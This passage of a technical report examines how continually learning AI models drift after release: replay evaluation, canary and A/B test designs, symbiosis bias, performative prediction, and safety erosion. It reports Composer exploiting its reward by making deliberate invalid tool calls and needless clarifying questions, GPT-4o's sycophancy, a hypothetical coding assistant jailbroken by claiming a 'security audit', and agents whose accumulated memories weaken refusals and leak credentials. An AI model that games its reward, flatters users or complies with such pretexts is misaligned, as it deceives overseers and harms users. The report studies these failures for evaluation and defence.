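If they add the record to the history, the learner updates. If c is small enough to keep this number at or below 1 on every record, the learner's history has the right probabilities. A larger c keeps more records, but the history contains too many of the choices the old policy made most often. An error early in the history can affect every later choice, so the worst-case bias in the average reward grows with the length of the run.

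The researchers tried this on a classification task in which a learner guessed one of four categories and was told only whether it was right. The learner updated after every 15 examples over a run of 300. Ordinary replay estimated the true error rate with a root mean square error of about 1.8 percentage points. The new method's error was 0.9 points when it allowed a little bias, but 9.5 points at the most permissive setting. Ordinary replay could not produce any runs of 500 examples.

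On records from a search engine, the new method kept about 13,000 of every 20,000 records, while ordinary replay kept about 900. That test used a fixed policy, so the only evidence on learners comes from the short classification task. If the log is uniformly random and the learner doesn't randomize its choices, the method can't keep more than one record in K, because the other records don't match the learner's choices. Time in the log then still passes K times too fast for the learner.

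### Recent work on learners and changing conditions

Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, ask whether the log of an ordinary A/B test can be used to judge if a learning algorithm is worth releasing. They trained several algorithms on simulated logs of 3,000 records, estimated the algorithms' rewards with the doubly robust method, and ran them for 500 steps in a simulator. When different options suited different people, the algorithms did much better than showing everyone the same option, as the estimates had predicted.

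The estimates were less useful for choosing between the algorithms. They measure a fixed rule, while the algorithms' choices depend on what has happened so far. Chance also had a large effect on the ranking in the simulator. In one setting, an algorithm earned more than a rule that always made the best choice, which can only have been luck. Alves and colleagues therefore recommend the method for rough screening. The test conditions favoured the method even for that use, because the simulator used the same reward probabilities as the logs.

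*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) tries to estimate a policy's value at a later date, when tastes may have changed. Its example is music listeners who want different songs at weekends or in different seasons. Because these changes recur, a long enough log contains earlier examples of them, but it cannot contain examples of a change that the new algorithm itself will cause.

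The old system may have been learning while it recorded the log. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, proves that this can make the log almost useless for tasks with many steps and hidden conditions. In the paper's example, the old system visits every hidden condition often, but its resets erase the information needed to estimate the new policy's value. The number of recorded episodes needed grows in proportion to (3/2)^H, where H is the number of steps per episode, so going from 10 steps to 50 multiplies it by about 11 million. Jajoo built the example to be difficult, so it doesn't show how often real logs fail in this way.

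A language model can write so many different replies that log-matching replay would keep almost nothing, which is one reason traffic replay examines fresh replies instead. Weighting is also especially hard for language-model agents. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared how likely recorded runs were under a new agent and under the old one. The ratios spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, so a single run could outweigh all the others.

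The researchers instead trained a world model, a simulator that learns from recorded runs how an environment responds to an agent's actions. They used it to rank agents on four tasks, including online shopping and answering questions. Its rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with real performance, compared with −0.61 for importance weighting. However, five of the six comparisons ranked only five versions of an agent, which differed in how often they acted at random, from never to always. Ranking them by their share of random actions would probably also have done very well. The agents were also fixed checkpoints, so the study didn't test whether a world model could predict how an agent changes as it learns.

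In *Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning Evaluation Methodologies*, Sujit, Braga and colleagues (2022) feed recorded data to a learner a little at a time and measure its performance as it learns. On one standard set of simulated robot tasks, most algorithms reached about 90 per cent of their final performance with half the data. This method is a useful test of an update rule, but the recorded data don't change in response to what the learner would have done. Scoring the learner also requires running it in the environment, which a firm may be unable to do safely before release.

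### The old system's influence on the log

All these methods rely on records that the old system helped to shape. Suppose a news site's old algorithm favoured politics, and the new one learns to favour celebrity stories because they get more clicks. Over several months, readers who came for politics may leave, and editors may commission more celebrity stories. In a replay, the politics readers keep arriving because they are in the log. Weighting can correct for which articles the old algorithm showed those readers, but it can't add the readers and articles that the new algorithm would have brought in.

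The repeated views at Yahoo were a small example of the same problem. Users' reactions to a story depended on how often they had already seen it, which depended on the system that chose the stories. The researchers could correct for this because they knew about it and could identify repeated views. Correcting for readers who left the site would be much harder.

Showing random articles to a small share of visitors measures how today's visitors respond to today's articles, which is very useful for predicting the first days after a release. But the old algorithm still influences the results, because those visitors chose to come to a site it had been running. The longer the new algorithm runs, the less its visitors may resemble them.

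## Shadow copies, canaries and A/B tests of models that learn

Engineers can run the new version beside the current one on live traffic instead of relying on old records. They have to decide which requests the new version receives and who sees its answers. If the model learns continually, they also have to decide what it trains on during the test, and this largely determines what the test can predict.

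### What the new version learns from

| Set-up | What the new version trains on | What the test can predict | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow that does not update | Nothing | Crashes, delays and disagreements at release | Users' reactions and all later learning |
| Shadow that updates | Outcomes of the current system's choices | Whether the update process runs reliably on live data | How the model learns from its own choices |
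| Canary with its own training data | Outcomes of its own choices, for a few users | Live behaviour at release and the first stretch of learning | Most of the learning that follows a full release |
| Canary that shares training data | Outcomes of both versions' choices, mostly the current system's | Live behaviour while the current system still supplies data | Behaviour once the current system is gone |

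An A/B test of a learning model usually covers more users than a canary, but it involves the same choice between separate and shared training data.

A shadow copy that does not update tests only a snapshot of the model. If CodeBot's engineers keep the January version running silently after the release, they can also use it as the saved checkpoint they need to measure the drift gap.

### Why a learning shadow trains on the wrong experience

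Suppose the engineers let a shadow version of CodeBot update. A programmer asks how to store passwords, the current version suggests a well-known library, and the programmer accepts. The shadow would have suggested writing the encryption from scratch, but nobody saw that suggestion. The shadow can learn that programmers like the library, but not how they would react to its own idea. As with traffic replay, the test therefore can't show whether their reactions would train the model to drop the idea or repeat it.

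In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) studied this kind of learning with programs that play Atari video games. In one experiment, they trained a program for a while and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy kept learning from the original's play. The copy's own play quickly got worse in all but the easiest games.

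According to the researchers, the copy had little data about moves the original rated poorly, because the original rarely made them. A neural network uses the same parameters to judge common and rare moves, so training on the common ones also shifted the copy's estimates for the rare ones, and some became too high. When the copy played, it chose these overrated moves. A program that trains on its own games would have tried such a move, scored badly and lowered its estimate. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) calls this a self-correction mechanism.

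In another experiment, both programs played, and the researchers varied how much of the second program's training data came from its own games. With 10 to 20 per cent, the gap between the two shrank considerably, and with 50 per cent it disappeared. Extra training on the same data made the second program worse. It did better when the first program made more random moves, which suggests that a learning shadow is more informative if the current system sometimes explores.

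These results come from game-playing programs in 2021, and the effect may be much smaller or larger in a language model. But a shadow of any kind of model lacks users' reactions to its own answers. A learning shadow may also deteriorate in ways it would not after release, so a bad result doesn't prove that the update rule is bad. Learning shadows are more useful for testing the training pipeline, such as whether training keeps up with incoming data and whether a damaged batch stops it.

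### Why a small canary learns slowly

A canary that trains only on its own users' reactions learns from the right experience, but gets little of it. If a full release would produce N interactions a day, a canary with a share s of users produces s × N. The time it needs to collect as much data as a full release collects in d days is therefore:

d / s days

A canary with 1 per cent of users needs 100 days to gather as much data as a full release gathers in one. A two-week canary therefore covers only about the first three hours and twenty minutes of learning after a full release, and covering six months would take about 50 years. The canary may detect a doubled error rate within hours, as it would in ordinary software, but engineers learn mostly about the snapshot they released. Abensur and colleagues consider it counterproductive to start a bandit algorithm at Outbrain on a small share of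 traffic, because this limits its learning.

Running the canary for longer also doesn't fully substitute for giving it more users, because over 100 days programmers adopt new libraries and websites replace their articles, while the canary learns at a hundredth of the normal speed. Log-matching replay has the same problem. Giving the canary 20 per cent of users would cut the wait to five days for each day of full release, but expose 20 times as many people to its faults.

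This calculation applies to models that pool what they learn from different users. CodeBot pools programmers' feedback in its parameters, so it learns more slowly in a canary than it would after a full release. If a chatbot instead keeps a separate memory for each person, someone in a 1 per cent canary builds up that memory as fast as they would after a full release. A three-month canary can then show what three months of memory does, at least for the kinds of users in it.

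### Symbiosis bias

Engineers can speed up a canary's learning by training both versions on data from all users. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) describes this as standard practice in online A/B tests. A 1 per cent canary then has as much training data as it would after a full release, but about 99 per cent of it comes from the current system's choices. The canary therefore learns much as a learning shadow does, with a little data from its own choices. After the full release, the new version learns only from its own choices.

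Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error "symbiosis bias". Each version trains partly on data the other produced, so the measured difference between them is not the difference a company would see if it gave everyone one version or the other. A good test should remove this influence but keep the effect of each version's choices on its own later training, because that effect will continue after release.

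Suppose a website tests a new recommender that shows more untested articles. Showing these articles reduces clicks by 1 per 100 visits but produces better training data. Training on the new version's data adds 4 clicks per 100 visits, while training on the current version's data adds 2. If the site gave everyone the new recommender, it would gain a net 3 clicks per 100 visits, 1 more than with the current version.

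In an A/B test that gives each version half the users and trains both on the pooled data, both recommenders gain about 3 clicks from training. The new one still loses clicks to its experiments, so it appears to be 1 click behind. The site would reject the new recommender even though it is better, no matter how many users it tested.

Brennan and colleagues looked for this bias in a live test on a large recommendation service. The new version promoted recently published content, and the service assigned each country to the new version or the current one. In countries that kept the current version, people also watched or read recent content more, and the increase was larger where their tastes had overlapped more with those of people in countries on the new version. In countries with the new version, the overlap made almost no difference.

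Shared training data would produce this pattern, because users of the new version reveal which recent items are popular, and the current version then recommends those items to people with similar tastes. But the evidence is a correlation across countries, based on changes from before the test to during it. Countries with similar tastes may also follow the same trends for other reasons, and people may share links across borders. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not rigorously established how much of the bias good clusters remove.

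### Three ways to separate the versions

Brennan and colleagues compare three designs for reducing the bias. The first assigns clusters of similar users to one version or the other, as the live test did with countries. Both versions still train on all the data, but most of what a version learns about a user comes from people in the same cluster. If that share is three quarters in the website example, the new recommender correctly appears to be ahead, but by half a click instead of one.

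Clusters make the result noisier because a company has far fewer countries than users. Brennan and colleagues estimate that with N users in C clusters, the random error grows by a factor of roughly √(N/C), which would be 100 for a million users in 100 countries. This is close to a worst case, since it is accurate only if all the users in a country vary together, but even a much smaller increase could hide a difference of half a click.

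In a data-diverted test, engineers assign users individually and train each version only on its own users' data. Outbrain runs its tests this way, labelling every choice and click with the version responsible. Each version has less data than it would after release, which may hurt one version more than the other. In the website example, if halving the data halves the clicks gained from it, the new recommender gains 2 clicks and loses 1 while the current one gains 1, so the test shows a tie.

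The distortion can be worse when the groups differ in size, because a model serving 1 per cent of users trains on far less data than one serving 99 per cent. Engineers can instead compare two groups of equal size, each with its own training data, and exclude everyone else, who stays on the current version. This is fairer, although both versions still learn more slowly than they would at full scale. Training and storing separate models also becomes expensive for a company that runs many tests at once.

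The last design, user-corpus co-diversion, divides the content as well as the users. Users of the new version see one half of the articles and users of the current version see the other, so neither version can learn about an article from the other's users. But everyone has fewer articles to choose from, which will bias the result if one version depends more on a large catalogue.

In simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, all three designs generally reduced the bias. In the main comparison, dividing both users and content worked best and clustering worked least well, but the order depended on the algorithms being compared and how neatly the users fell into groups. With pooled data, the test in the worst cases overstated how often users accepted recommendations nearly tenfold. Clustering had the advantage of not introducing a new bias from smaller datasets.

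### Sharing only some of the data

Engineers can also keep the other version's data but give some of it less weight. In *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, Si (2023) proposes weighting each record by how likely it is to have come from the version being trained. If the current recommender shows an article that the new one would almost never show, that record gets little weight in the new one's training. Brennan and colleagues warn that these probabilities may be hard to estimate in practice.

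Oh and colleagues use a simpler rule for advertising auctions, where a model chooses an advertisement and bids for the space to show it. They train the new model on a record from the current one only if the new model would have ranked the chosen advertisement highly enough and bid a similar or higher price. They can vary how strict each condition is.

The measure of success was how closely a model matched a reference model trained only on data from the new version. In simulation, training on pooled data led to about eight times as much deviation from the reference as training on separate data. Keeping only the 22 per cent of the current model's records where both models would have chosen the same advertisement led to about a third less deviation than training on separate data.

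They then tried this in live auctions. For two days, the new version handled all the traffic, which produced the reference model. For the next two days, the current and new versions each handled half, producing mixed records. They then trained four models on different selections from those records and ran them beside the reference for three days, giving each of the five 20 per cent of the traffic.

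Clicks cost an average of 19.6 units of local currency with the reference model, 9.7 with the model trained on pooled data, 10.7 with the one trained on separate data, and 20.0 and 24.9 with the two trained on filtered data. The aim was to match the reference, so a lower cost is not a better result. The models trained on filtered data came closer, but the evidence is weak. The 95 per cent intervals all overlap, and one runs from 10.8 to 131.5. The test covered only one advertiser on one exchange, and the reference model was trained on different days from the others.

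The method is also risky, because engineers have to give the new version all the traffic before they know whether it performs well. Oh and colleagues limited their potential losses by using the method in only a small part of the market. A company that could safely use it across its whole service would have less need for a canary.

### When shared data picks the wrong winner

A test can misjudge the size of a difference and still identify the better version. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, find that when bandit algorithms share data, a test still ranks them correctly if the worse one does badly because it explores too much, but reverses the ranking if the worse one explores too little. They prove this for certain well-known algorithms and offer it as a general observation about others.

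Suppose a greedy learner has to choose repeatedly between two options, which succeed with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. It tries each once and then always picks the one with the higher success rate so far. There is a 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 chance that the better option fails on its first try and the worse one succeeds. The better option then has a recorded success rate of zero, and the worse one's rate always stays above zero, so the learner never tries the better option again.

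Choosing the worse option yields 0.2 fewer successes per round on average. A learner stuck with it for 100,000 rounds loses 20,000 successes, so the expected loss is at least 0.16 × 20,000 = 3,200. The true figure is higher because the learner can also get stuck after other unlucky starts.

A second learner works the same way, except that it picks at random 10 per cent of the time. Half of those random picks are the worse option, so it loses about 0.05 × 0.2 × 100,000 = 1,000 successes, plus a few from early mistakes. It is the better learner to release.

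Now suppose that engineers run both learners in an A/B test with shared data, and each handles 100,000 rounds. If the greedy learner starts out on the worse option, the other learner's random picks soon show that the better option succeeds more often. The greedy learner then switches without having done any of this exploration itself.

| Learner | Successes lost per 100,000 rounds, alone | Successes lost per 100,000 rounds, sharing data |
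|---|---|---|
| Greedy | At least 3,200 | Probably a few dozen at most |
| Random 10 per cent of the time | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |

The greedy learner wins the test by nearly 1,000 successes. But if the company releases it to everyone and retires the other learner, then once the greedy learner has to learn new options from scratch, it will lose at least 2,200 more successes per 100,000 rounds than the other would have.

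The error can be even more misleading when the other learner explores efficiently. If that learner picks at random with probability proportional to 1/t in round t, its total loss over T rounds grows only as log T, because the sum of 1/t up to T is roughly log T. The greedy learner's loss when it runs alone grows in proportion to T, because it stays stuck forever in a fixed share of runs. The true difference between the learners therefore also grows in proportion to T.

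Li and colleagues prove that, with shared data, the greedy learner's expected loss stays below a constant however long the test runs. The other learner's loss still grows as log T, so the greedy learner appears to lead by an amount of order log T when it is in fact far behind. If engineers extend the test from 10,000 rounds to 1,000,000, the true difference grows about 100-fold, while log T grows by only half. In the worked example, the false lead grows in proportion to T because the other learner never reduces its exploration.

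Shared data does not cause a reversal when the worse learner explores too much. A learner that picks at random 40 per cent of the time misses about 4,000 successes per 100,000 rounds, with or without another learner's data. It will do worse than one that picks at random 10 per cent of the time, both in the test and after release. Li and colleagues prove similar results for families of ε-greedy and UCB algorithms that explore at different rates.

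Sharing data can even make a single test more reliable. In their simulations of two UCB algorithms, the better one won more often with shared data than when each ran separately, probably because both received the same lucky or unlucky outcomes. When two learners differed only in how accurate their initial beliefs were, the better one still usually won with shared data, but less often than when they ran separately, probably because the shared data helped the other correct its beliefs.

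### The ramp-up check

Engineers often do not know in advance whether a new algorithm explores too little. Li and colleagues suggest looking for signs of this while gradually increasing its share of users. If the apparent winner really is better, giving it more users should improve the average result across both groups, so if that average gets worse, engineers should suspect that the test picked the wrong winner and investigate.

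In the worked example, the second learner alone would lose about 1,000 successes per 100,000 rounds. If each learner handled half the rounds, the overall loss would be about 500. If the greedy learner handled 90 per cent, the loss would be perhaps 150, because the other 10 per cent would still supply enough exploration. Engineers who stopped there would have seen only improvement, but if the greedy learner handled every round, the loss would be at least 3,200.

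The warning also came late in the simulation by Li and colleagues, which compared a greedy learner with a UCB algorithm over 200 users. The overall result worsened sharply only when the greedy learner had about 96 per cent of the traffic. The check is therefore more useful for stopping the last step of a release than for deciding whether to begin one, and engineers need to keep the old version ready until they have seen results at full traffic.

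Even then, the warning may come too late. The analysis starts each stage with an empty record, whereas a real learner would keep what it learned at earlier stages. A greedy news recommender could reach 100 per cent of users while still relying on what the old algorithm had discovered about current articles. Its results would fall only after the site replaced those articles, perhaps days after the release passed the check. Engineers can look for this by continuing the check until the site has replaced most of its content, or by giving the new version a separate group of users and no access to the old version's data.

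The analysis also assumes that all users have the same fixed preferences and don't influence one another. A ramp-up takes several days or weeks, so a change in preferences during a holiday could cause a false warning or hide a real decline. Differences between users also matter, because if each user had an entirely separate model, other people's data would have little effect and there would be almost no symbiosis bias to detect. Li and colleagues report testing the check only in simulation.

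## How live feedback moves a model away from the tested version

After a full release, a continually learning model trains on people's reactions to its own output. Tests before release only partly capture this feedback. Several mechanisms can then widen the drift gap, often at once.

The model's choices determine which feedback it gets. If CodeBot, a hypothetical coding assistant, stops suggesting a certain library, programmers can no longer accept or reject that suggestion, so CodeBot gets no evidence that it should start again. An A/B test can hide this problem if the versions being compared share training data, because each version also learns from feedback on the other's suggestions. This effect is called symbiosis bias.

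Users also adapt to the model. Suppose programmers discover that CodeBot will write an attack tool if they mention a security audit. Soon many users mention an audit, some of them falsely, and the next update trains CodeBot on many attack tools that users accepted. The January test had no such prompts because nobody had discovered the phrase yet.

Engineers usually can't measure the quality they want, so they train on something they can count, such as whether a programmer keeps a suggestion. CodeBot can raise that count by writing better code or by writing code that looks right but fails a month later, and training rewards both equally.

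New learning can also overwrite old behaviour, because the same parameters produce both refusals and ordinary answers. According to *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), even harmless training data can make a model less safe by disturbing parameters that its safe behaviour depends on. If CodeBot trains only on suggestions that programmers accepted, its new data contain no refusals, so the training does not reinforce that behaviour. Storing memories doesn't change the parameters, but many notes on how to finish tasks can still outweigh an instruction to be careful.

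### When a prediction changes what it predicts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical account of models that influence their own future data. The paper calls a prediction "performative" if it affects the outcome being predicted. In its example, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default and charges more interest, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

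Suppose that 10 in 1,000 borrowers default at the bank's basic interest rate. The bank charges more as the predicted number of defaults rises, and each predicted default causes s extra ones. If the model predicts θ defaults per 1,000, the actual number will average:

10 + s × θ

The bank's old records come from a time when everyone paid the basic rate. A model trained on them predicts 10, which matches other old records exactly in an offline test. After release, with s = 0.5, the prediction of 10 leads to 15 defaults. The bank refits the model to the new data, and the new prediction of 15 leads to 17.5 defaults. After the next refit, the model predicts 17.5, which leads to 18.75. The predictions approach 20, where they would stop changing because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

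A bank that monitored only accuracy would see the error start at 5 at release and halve with every refit. It might conclude that retraining had solved the problem, even though the default rate had doubled.

For any s between −1 and 1, the predictions settle at 10 / (1 − s), and each refit multiplies the remaining distance to that value by s. When s is close to 1, a small change in s moves the end point a lot, from 100 at s = 0.9 to 200 at s = 0.95. The bank can't determine which value of s is right from its old records, because they all come from the same interest rate.

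If s is above 1, the model never settles. With s at 1.2, the predictions go from 10 to 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and the steps keep growing until something outside the equation stops them, such as the bank no longer lending.

A prediction can also discourage the outcome, as when drivers avoid a road because an app forecasts heavy traffic. With s at −1, the predictions alternate between 10 and 0 forever. Moving only halfway to the new data at each refit stops the alternation, because the first step lands on 5, where the model is stable. When s is above 1, smaller steps slow the climb but don't stop it. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining settles in a broader class of problems if engineers also use data from earlier rounds.

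Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition under which repeated retraining converges to a single stable model:

ε × β / γ < 1

Here, ε is the most the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. β and γ describe the loss, the error score that training minimises. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. γ is the loss's minimum curvature, which measures how precisely the data determine the best parameters. Each refit multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, β equals γ, so the condition is that ε is below 1. In the bank example, ε is the absolute value of s.

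If the condition fails, or if the loss has no minimum curvature, retraining may never converge. Perdomo and colleagues show this with counterexamples, but other models that break the condition may still converge.

A stable model best predicts the outcomes it causes, but a different model might be more accurate because it causes outcomes that are easier to predict. Suppose a borrower's chance of repaying is 70 per cent plus a fifth of the amount by which the predicted chance exceeds 50 per cent. The stable model predicts 75 per cent and is right on average. The model with the lowest squared error predicts 83 per cent, according to the formula that Perdomo and colleagues derive for such a case. This overstates the true chance, now about 77 per cent, but the higher prediction has also made repayment more certain and so easier to predict. An update rule that searched directly for the lowest live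 error would find this model.

The theory fits language models only loosely, because their loss doesn't have the required curvature. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) replaces this requirement with a condition on the model's predictions, under which retraining gets close to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data, but CodeBot's data also depends on what programmers remember of its behaviour last month. Nobody could calculate ε for CodeBot from its test results, but the theory does show that a test on old records leaves out how strongly users' behaviour responds to a change in the model. A fund whose own trades create the price patterns it trains on has the same problem.

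### Cursor's updates every five hours

Cursor, the code-editor company, trains its coding model Composer on the reactions of real users, a method it calls real-time reinforcement learning. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post from March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that Cursor does this because simulated training environments can reproduce a programmer's computer well but not the programmer's reactions.

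In each cycle, Cursor records how users of its editor respond to the current checkpoint and converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It then adjusts all of the model's parameters and tests the new checkpoint on several benchmarks, including its own CursorBench. If it finds no significant regressions, it releases the checkpoint to users. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data come from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

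A Cursor post reports an A/B test in which training on live user feedback improved Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and response times fell by 10.3 per cent. The post gives no sample size, duration or margin of error, and doesn't explain which data each version trained on. The first two measures also reflect the kind of user reactions that Cursor trains on, so they might improve even if the code did not.

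Live training also taught Composer two ways to exploit its reward. One involved the tool calls it makes to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalize asking too many, and the share of responses with edits began to fall. According to the post, that share would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not changed the reward.

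Cursor found the needless questions by monitoring live use. The post doesn't explain how engineers found the broken calls, and it doesn't mention the offline tests catching either problem. The tests could easily have missed the broken calls. If Composer made them only on tasks it would have failed anyway, its benchmark score would have stayed the same.

Small changes can add up if a test compares each checkpoint only with the one before. Suppose that Composer's editing rate falls by 1 per cent with each update and the test allows a fall of 2 per cent. After 20 updates, or a little over four days, the rate would be 18 per cent lower, though every checkpoint would have passed. The post doesn't specify Cursor's actual limits or whether the company also compares new checkpoints with much older ones.

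Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are less likely to go undetected in live training than in simulation, because real users notice when the model fails to do its job. This is true of some failures, and Cursor did find and fix these two. But the argument holds only if users' complaints affect the reward, and Cursor had been discarding the examples that would have shown the broken calls. Cursor is also reporting on its own product and chose which problems to describe.

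### When users like the worse model

Users don't always object when a model gets worse. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. The model was then the default in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

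OpenAI trained, tested and released this as a discrete update, so it is not a case of continual learning. The new model was sycophantic from its first day, which makes the error a release gap. The case is still relevant because OpenAI trained the model partly on users' reactions, which a continually learning model would also learn from.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

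The offline tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company relied on the test results and rolled it out on 24 and 25 April. By 27 April, OpenAI had recognised that the model was sycophantic and changed its standing instructions to reduce this. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

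OpenAI's A/B tests measure, among other things, the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the company had added to training. A model that learns to win approval by flattery will do well on such a test, however many users take part. The testers' unease was useful because it did not depend on that feedback. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block releases over such concerns, even when the A/B results look good.

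A continually learning model that trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could become sycophantic in the same way, even after passing a test for sycophancy. The change might also be harder to notice, because CodeBot's users would see the new personality develop gradually, whereas OpenAI's users got it all at once.

### Agents that learn from harmless work

In controlled experiments, researchers can give a model the same safety test before and after a known period of learning. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) did this with agents that changed their memory, parameters or working procedures.

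One experiment used SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarises its past attempts as strategies for later tasks. The researchers ran it with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds on 50 ordinary programming problems. The model refused 99.4 per cent of requests for malicious code before these rounds, but only 54.4 per cent afterwards, with the strategies in its prompt. The share of requests that led to a successful attack rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. For the remaining quarter of requests, the model neither refused nor produced code that counted as a successful attack.

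Another experiment simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B and tested the agent on ten queries after every tenth round. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had given a customer an unjustified refund and received a high rating, and afterwards it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. A test that stopped at round 50 would have found no drift. But ten queries and a single simulated history can't show how often this happens.

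*SEABench* (2026) criticises the study for not showing that the learning, rather than chance or something else, caused particular failures. The fall in SE-Agent's refusals, about 72 of the 160 test requests, is too large for chance to explain. But the strategies also made the prompt longer, and a long prompt might make a model less cautious whatever it contains.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested that explanation in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026). They let agents build up memories only from harmless tasks, such as using websites or doing simulated housework, and then gave them harmful requests. For comparison, they removed the memories and lengthened the standing instructions by the same amount. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on BrowserART, a test for agents that use a web browser.

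| Model | Before learning | With memories | Without memories, prompt equally long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The longer prompt had little effect, so the content of the memories caused most of the increase. In a related experiment, the researchers built the memory in advance, and the success rate rose for all seven models on all three safety tests. Some increases were small, such as from 56.6 to 58.4 per cent, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise in every case.

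Zhao and colleagues think the memories made agents more inclined to act. A record of a completed task describes how to proceed but not when to stop. Agents became less safe when they retrieved more of these records at a time. But when the researchers read through the cases in which a safe response had become unsafe, they found that in some the memory had only helped the agent format its commands correctly. On the housework test, this was the main reason for the change in 39 per cent of Claude's cases and 26.5 per cent of GPT-4o's. Those agents may have been just as likely to attempt harmful actions before, but less able to carry them out.

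The success rate rose quickly at first and then stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. In runs of about 800 steps, safety continued to decline. A fairly short test would therefore have revealed much of this drift, unlike the sudden change in the customer-service experiment.

### Separating the effect of memory from a change in requests

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) show in *Remembering More, Risking More* why counting failures over time isn't enough. They ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, in the period before its collapse. Privacy leaks and other violations built up over the months, but they also built up for an assistant with no memory, because the messages were becoming more sensitive.

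To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved the assistant's memory after every 200 interactions and ran the same 40 test messages with each saved version and with no memory. A case counted only if the reply was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and the unsafe content came from the memory. In two simulated offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, each with about 4,000 interactions, the rate of such cases rose to between 30 and 50 per cent for several types of memory. Most of the increase remained when the researchers shuffled the order of the interactions, so the increase came mainly from the amount stored.

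In a typical failure, an assistant retrieves one patient's records while answering another patient with the same illness. This happens because the assistant has more private information that it can retrieve by mistake, not because it has become more willing to break a rule.

The researchers chose messages that had already caused trouble in a pilot run, so these rates are not forecasts for real offices. A random set of messages gave lower rates with the same upward trend. The measure also ignores cases where memory turned an unsafe reply into a safe one, so it can't show whether memory did more harm than good.

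The researchers found a similar trend in newer agents that can read files and run commands on a user's computer. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 with up to 20,000 tokens of routine memories. In all seven combinations of model and agent software, the agents exposed passwords or other credentials more often as the memory grew. The rate rose least for Opus and most for Haiku. GPT-5.4 reached 10 per cent in one agent and 30 per cent in another, so a test of the model in one product may not predict its drift in another. But there were only 20 test tasks, so each task accounts for five percentage points of the rate.

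A bad memory can be hard to remove once an agent has used it. If CodeBot summarises an unsafe note and later turns the summary into a reusable procedure, deleting the note leaves the procedure in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, found little evidence on whether engineers can repair everything derived from a bad memory, or whether the problem returns when learning resumes.

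### Changes to parameters and procedures

Most of the experiments on parameters used small models. Shao and colleagues ran a method called Absolute Zero, in which a model invents programming problems, solves them and trains on whether its answers were correct. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps and tested them on a set of harmful requests every 10 steps. The share of safe responses fell gradually, although the method does not deliberately train the model on anything harmful. Further safety training raised one model's share from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its starting level.

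They also compared a computer-using agent before and after it trained on increasingly difficult tasks. Before training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterward it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites. This is consistent with overwriting, since the new tasks rewarded completion and not refusal.

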